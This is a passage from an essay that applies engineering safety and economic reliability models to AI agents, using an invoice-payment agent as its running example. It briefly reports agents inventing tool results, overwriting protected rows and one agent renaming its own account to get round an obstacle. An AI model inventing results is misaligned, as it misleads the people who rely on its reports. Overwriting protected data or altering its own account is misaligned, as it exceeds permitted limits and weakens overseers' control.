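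Every component met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. Leveson uses Charles Perrow's term "system accident" for an accident that arises from the interaction of parts rather than the failure of one. She also classifies the loss of Mars Polar Lander as a system accident, because its software mistook sensor noise for a sign that the spacecraft had landed.

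Instead of counting failures, she treats safety as a control problem. The designer states constraints that the whole system must obey, then gives some part of it the authority to enforce them and the feedback to detect when they are at risk of being violated. In the reactor, the constraint would be that cooling must keep pace with the catalyst. In the invoice job, it might be that the company never pays more than the price in force. None of the seven steps is assigned to enforce that constraint. If nobody filed the amendment, the agent can search the folder as instructed, copy the price correctly and pay exactly the approved amount, and the company still loses €80.

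Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* extends the argument to organisations. The car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, the first officer had left the deck early to keep to the schedule, and the captain had no indicator light to show whether the doors were shut. The ship also sat low at the bow because the dock didn't suit it, and its car deck had no dividers to contain the water. The people responsible for the ship, the harbour and the timetable each made decisions that seemed reasonable from their own position.

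The book concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". For agents, this is a reason to test constraints on the finished job as well as each step. Improving the steps still matters, because agents also invent tool results, overwrite protected rows and produce childlike drawings. These are ordinary failures of a part, and a better model or a check on the step can reduce them without redesigning the whole system.

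### Tight coupling

Perrow, a sociologist, argued that some systems will have accidents no matter how well people run them. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, summarise his theory and the main reply to it, and criticise both. Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A system is at risk if it has two properties:

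- Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see or understand.
- Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others, leaving little time or slack to respond.

Perrow thought that safety devices would not solve the problem because they add complexity. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. He concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

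Researchers of high-reliability organisations replied that some hazardous operations have very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grid management, and credited the safety of these operations to shared safety goals, learning from near misses, a culture of reliability and extensive backups.

Dulac and colleagues think this reply doesn't address Perrow's argument, because the operations it cites aren't tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The researchers also described organisations that understood their technology almost completely, which rules out interactive complexity. But Dulac and colleagues also find Perrow too pessimistic. Engineers can make systems safer without adding complexity by removing unnecessary connections, replacing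 a dangerous material or using plugs that fit only the right socket. They can also provide protection that works whatever the cause of an accident, such as lifeboats on a ship.

Agents have what Perrow calls interactive complexity, because any sentence in the record can influence any later choice, and nobody can list those influences in advance. Whether they are also tightly coupled depends on the job and the harness. Unlike a reactor, which can't wait for its operator, the invoice agent can wait a day for a clerk without harm. But during the port of Bun, agents that shared a folder were undoing one another's work within minutes. Perrow's theory is most useful here for deciding what to change. Separate folders and a delay before payment reduce the coupling, even if the model stays just as hard to understand.

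The high-reliability studies transfer less well to agents. Nobody understands a language model nearly as well as a carrier's crew understands a flight deck. The studies' measure of success can also overstate an agent's reliability. One of the researchers proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any surviving organisation would qualify, and recommend comparing accident rates for a given activity over a common period. Similarly, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a month could complete thousands of them harmlessly and still pay the wrong supplier every week.

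### Yield on a production line

Manufacturers routinely use a version of the product rule. The yield of a stage is the share of items that leave it in good condition, and the yield of a production line is the product of the yields of its stages. If circuit boards go through five stages that each spoil 5% of the good boards they receive, about 77% of the boards are good at the end.

If the factory tests the boards only at the end, it spends €50 on every board it starts, or about €65 per good board. If it tests after each stage and scraps the bad boards, the processing cost falls to about €58 per good board. The yield is still 77%, because testing raises it only if workers can repair bad boards. Testing after each stage therefore saves money only if a test costs less than about €1.35. If each stage spoils 20% of the boards, that limit rises to nearly €7.

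The same reasoning applies to agents, but the saving is usually different. Finishing a bad run may waste only a few cents of model use, which is less than it costs to have a clerk check it. An early check is valuable mainly because it allows a repair before the payment and keeps a false price out of the record. A false price in the record can cause errors in later runs, whereas a spoiled circuit board doesn't make the machines worse at handling the next one.

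Success rates are also easier to estimate in a factory, where a line makes thousands of nearly identical boards and each stage's yield can be measured. The next invoice an agent processes may be handwritten, cover two contracts or include a credit note, and last month's success rate may not apply to it.

### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 model of production after the failed seals. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, each of n workers does one task, and expected output is

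E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B.

Here k is the amount of capital, α is how strongly output responds to capital, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital if everyone works perfectly. Each q is one worker's quality, from 0 to 1, defined as the expected share of the product's value that survives that worker's task.

Because the qualities multiply, good workers gain most from good colleagues. Suppose two firms each need two workers, and the four available have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If the two best work together, the products are 0.81 and 0.25, a total of 1.06. If each firm hires one better and one worse worker, the total is 0.90. Kremer used this effect to explain why skilled people tend to work together, and why small differences in skill can lead to large differences in wages.

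For a company choosing models, the analogous advice would be to use strong models for every step of its most valuable jobs and cheap models for the rest. This advice depends on Kremer's assumption that several mediocre workers can't replace one good worker. Meyerson and colleagues did nearly the opposite when they used votes by a cheap model to solve their million-step puzzle. The assumption fails for agents wherever a program can compare answers, but is more plausible for a decision about a disputed charge.

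A quality of 0.9 can also mean two different things. It may mean that a worker does the task perfectly 90% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless. Or it may mean that the worker always reduces its value by 10%. The expected output is the same, but a customer would notice the difference. Suppose an agent writes a report in five steps, each with a quality of 0.9:

| | Each step succeeds or ruins the report | Each step takes away some value |
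|---|---|---|
| Typical result | 59% of reports are perfect, the rest worthless | Every report keeps 59% of its value |
| Accepted by a client who requires 80% of full value | 59% | None |
| Effect of trying again until a check approves | A perfect report after 1.7 attempts on average | No improvement |

Retrying works well for agents in the middle column but is useless for those in the last column, where only better work at each step can help. A pass-or-fail score can't show which column an agent belongs in. The partial scores in OSWorld 2.0 don't follow Kremer's formula because they add up credit for separate checkpoints. If each of the report's five parts had value on its own, the same agent would keep 90% of the total.

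In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) multiply the qualities of a worker's tasks to study what happens when machines take over some of them. The worker has a fixed amount of time and can spend more of it on the tasks that remain. Suppose a clerk divides a day equally among four tasks and does each with a quality of 0.8, for a product of 0.41. A machine then takes over two of them with a quality of 0.75. If the extra time raises the clerk's quality on the other two to 0.9, the product increases to 0.46, even though the machine does its two tasks worse than the clerk did.

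Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so a company may do best to automate several at once. They also conclude that workers' income can rise, because the tasks left to them become more valuable. Their model is about people, whose attention is limited. An agent with a fixed budget could likewise spend more of it on each step if it had fewer steps. But the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so giving an agent fewer tasks doesn't guarantee that it will work harder on them.

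### Longer chains and fewer human checks

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) examines how many steps an AI system should do before a person checks the result. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, and the AI system fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. The data scientist checks only the report before presenting it. Demirer and colleagues call the AI system's three steps an AI chain.

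In their model an attempt at a chain succeeds only if every step does. The person rejects a failed result and has the system repeat the whole chain until it succeeds. If t is the time needed to instruct the system and check the last step, the expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

where each q is now the chance that one step succeeds. Adding a step lengthens the expected wait for a success but requires no extra check.

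Suppose a task has three steps, giving an instruction and checking the result takes 10 minutes in total, and any attempt that fails its check is repeated. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, checking every step takes 33 minutes on average, and checking only the last takes 14. If each step succeeds half the time, checking every step takes 60 minutes on average, and checking only the last takes 80.

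The model also explains why a company might give AI a step that a person could do faster. Suppose the middle of three steps takes a person 8 minutes, while the AI system succeeds at it 80% of the time and at each of the other two 95% of the time. Considered alone, the middle step should go to the person, because using AI would take 12.5 minutes. But giving it to the person would split the chain and require a check on each side, for a total of 29 minutes. Letting the AI system do all three steps would take 14 minutes.

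If all steps are equally reliable, human time per step is lowest for a chain of about 1/(1 − q) steps:

| Success per step | Best chain length | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4–5 steps | 33–41% |
| 90% | 9–10 steps | 35–39% |
| 99% | 99–100 steps | About 37% |

At the best length, nearly two in three attempts fail. That failure rate is acceptable in the model because a failure only requires another check, but it would be unacceptable in a chain that ends in a payment.

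The result also depends on the clerk recognising every bad result. If a job has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, checking every step takes about 11 checks per job, and checking only the final result takes about three. If the clerk misses 5% of errors under either method, 5% of accepted jobs contain an error when every step is checked, compared with 9% when only the final result is checked. But errors are often harder to see at the end, as with the payment of €1,480. If the clerk misses 30% of errors in the final result, 36% of the jobs accepted by the final check are wrong.

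Demirer and colleagues assume that steps fail independently and that every new attempt has the same chance of success. METR's repeated runs suggest otherwise, because agents tend to keep succeeding or keep failing at the same task. For example, if the only price list in the folder is out of date, the invoice agent won't find the right price however many times it repeats its chain.

Their workplace evidence supports the idea of chains but doesn't measure their reliability. They combined descriptions of occupations with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, and found that steps done by AI tend to occur next to one another. AI does fewer of the suitable steps in occupations where those steps are scattered. It is also more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it does the neighbouring steps. A GPT model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, so mistakes in that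 order could affect all three results.

### People as the weak part

The economist Tyler Cowen suggested in an October 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *Does the O-Ring model hold for AIs?*, that people may become the least reliable part of a job as AI systems improve. If AI systems with an IQ of 160 work with people whose IQ is 120, he wrote, the O-ring model predicts productivity close to that of the people. The people may not understand the systems' best ideas, or they may make the whole process less dependable. He expected this to slow the spread of AI's benefits.

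The IQ figures are only an illustration. Kremer's equation multiplies the qualities of the parts, so the result is usually worse than the weakest part, and improving any other part still helps. This differs from the weakest-link rule in Cowen's summary of the model.

A clerk's review, like a model's review of its own answers, can lower reliability when most results are already right. If the clerk corrects 80% of the wrong payments and spoils 3% of the right ones, the review lowers accuracy once the agent gets more than 96.4% of payments right. A clerk who can pause a payment but must show a reason before changing it would do much less damage to correct ones.

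People can also limit output without making any mistakes. Queues for human review may be one reason coding activity has risen much faster than software releases. If so, the reviewers are a bottleneck, which Kremer's multiplication of qualities doesn't describe.

Cowen also asked whether AI systems could be one another's weak parts, so that two models working together would combine their shortcomings rather than their strengths. Kim and colleagues' experiments give this some support, since teams of agents often did worse than a single agent. But when one model only checks another and a program can determine which is right, the second model adds a chance to fix errors rather than another way to fail.

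### Which assumptions agents meet

| Comparison | Assumption | Do agents meet it? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger's failed joint | Nothing later can make up for the failure | At payments and other irreversible steps | Put the strictest checks there |
| Challenger's backup seal | A backup works when the first part fails | Often not, if both use one model or one document | Add a different source of evidence |
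| Mars Climate Orbiter | A step takes values from another on trust | Usually | Require units, dates and sources |
| Leveson's reactor | Every part follows its instructions | Sometimes, but agents also make plain mistakes | Check the whole job as well as the steps |
| Perrow's normal accidents | Interactions are hidden and leave no time to respond | Hidden, but there is often time | Add delays and separate workspaces |
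| High-reliability organisations | People understand the technology almost completely | No | Copy the separation between parts, not the confidence |
| Production yield | Each stage has a stable, measurable success rate | Only for similar, repeated work | Measure each kind of job separately |
| Kremer's O-ring model | Several weak workers can't replace a good one | Not where a program can compare answers | Consider votes by a cheaper model |
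| Chains with one human check | The checker sees every error, and a new attempt can succeed | Mainly where good tests exist | Use shorter chains where errors are hard to see |

Some differences affect every row. A shuttle's engines and O-rings have different designs, so a flaw in the O-rings' rubber doesn't mean the engines are flawed too. In the invoice job, one language model may read the invoice, choose the contract, write the payment and review the result, so a weakness in the model can appear at every step, including the review. Using one model also makes improvement easier. A factory would have to improve seven machines to improve seven steps, but one better model might raise all seven steps of the invoice job from 95% to 97.5%, which would lift the job's success rate from 70% to 84%.

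The reliability of an agent's step also depends on what happened before it. Repeated use can change machine parts too, and it had slightly enlarged the segments of Challenger's booster. Engineers can measure a segment before the next flight, but no comparable measurement shows how much a false statement in an agent's record will affect its next action. On the other hand, a harness can delete the record and restart the model, which is much easier than restoring a worn part.

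Agents also pass much of their information in ordinary language, which is easy to misread. A similar confusion occurred in 1995, when an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, meant to select a radio beacon called Rozo, which his chart identified by the letter R. That letter selected a different beacon in the flight computer, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake, from hurried pilots to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. A name such as "the current contract" can be just as ambiguous to an agent, and no standard specifies which file it refers to.

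The hardest difference to handle is that an agent writes part of its own specification as it works. Engineers call a component reliable if it does what its specification requires. The reactor's computer had fixed requirements, so Leveson could say with confidence that it had met them. An invoice agent may write itself a plan that includes "use the price list in the contract folder" and follow it perfectly. If the result is wrong, a tester who judges the steps against the plan will find every later step correct and attribute the error to how the steps combine, while one who judges them against the company's request will find that the planning step failed. A tester has to choose one of these standards before calculating any per-step reliability, and the choice can change the figure.

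### Changing the plan and trying again

Unlike a seal or a fixed program, an agent can also notice that its instructions don't suit the situation and choose another way to reach the goal. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a pilot who did this in 1972, when a cargo door on his DC-10 opened in flight and part of the passenger floor collapsed, disabling the control cables. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, had taught himself to steer with the engines alone because he was worried about this kind of damage, and he landed safely. A model of fixed parts in series would have predicted the loss of the aircraft once the cables failed.

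The same freedom to change plans can also cause failures. The agent that couldn't find Alex Turner changed its plan too, by renaming its own account. A company that wants the benefit of this freedom has to let the agent choose its method while the harness enforces the few constraints that no method may break, such as the payment limit. This approach is close to Leveson's idea of control and is easier to apply to an agent than a full list of permitted actions.

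Retrying a step with an agent is also much cheaper than launching another rocket. A company can have an agent extract the figures from an invoice five times for less than the cost of one phone call to the supplier. It can run copies of the agent at the same time, although the copies may make the same mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

Copies also help developers investigate failures. The Rogers Commission couldn't launch Challenger again to see whether a warmer O-ring would have held, so its engineers relied on small test rigs that didn't fully reproduce the real joint. A developer who has saved an invoice agent's record and files can restart the agent fifty times from just before the contract search, using a simulated bank and supplier, and include the amendment in the folder for half of the runs. If the agent pays €1,400 in nearly all the runs with the amendment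 and €1,480 in the runs without it, the missing amendment caused the overpayment.
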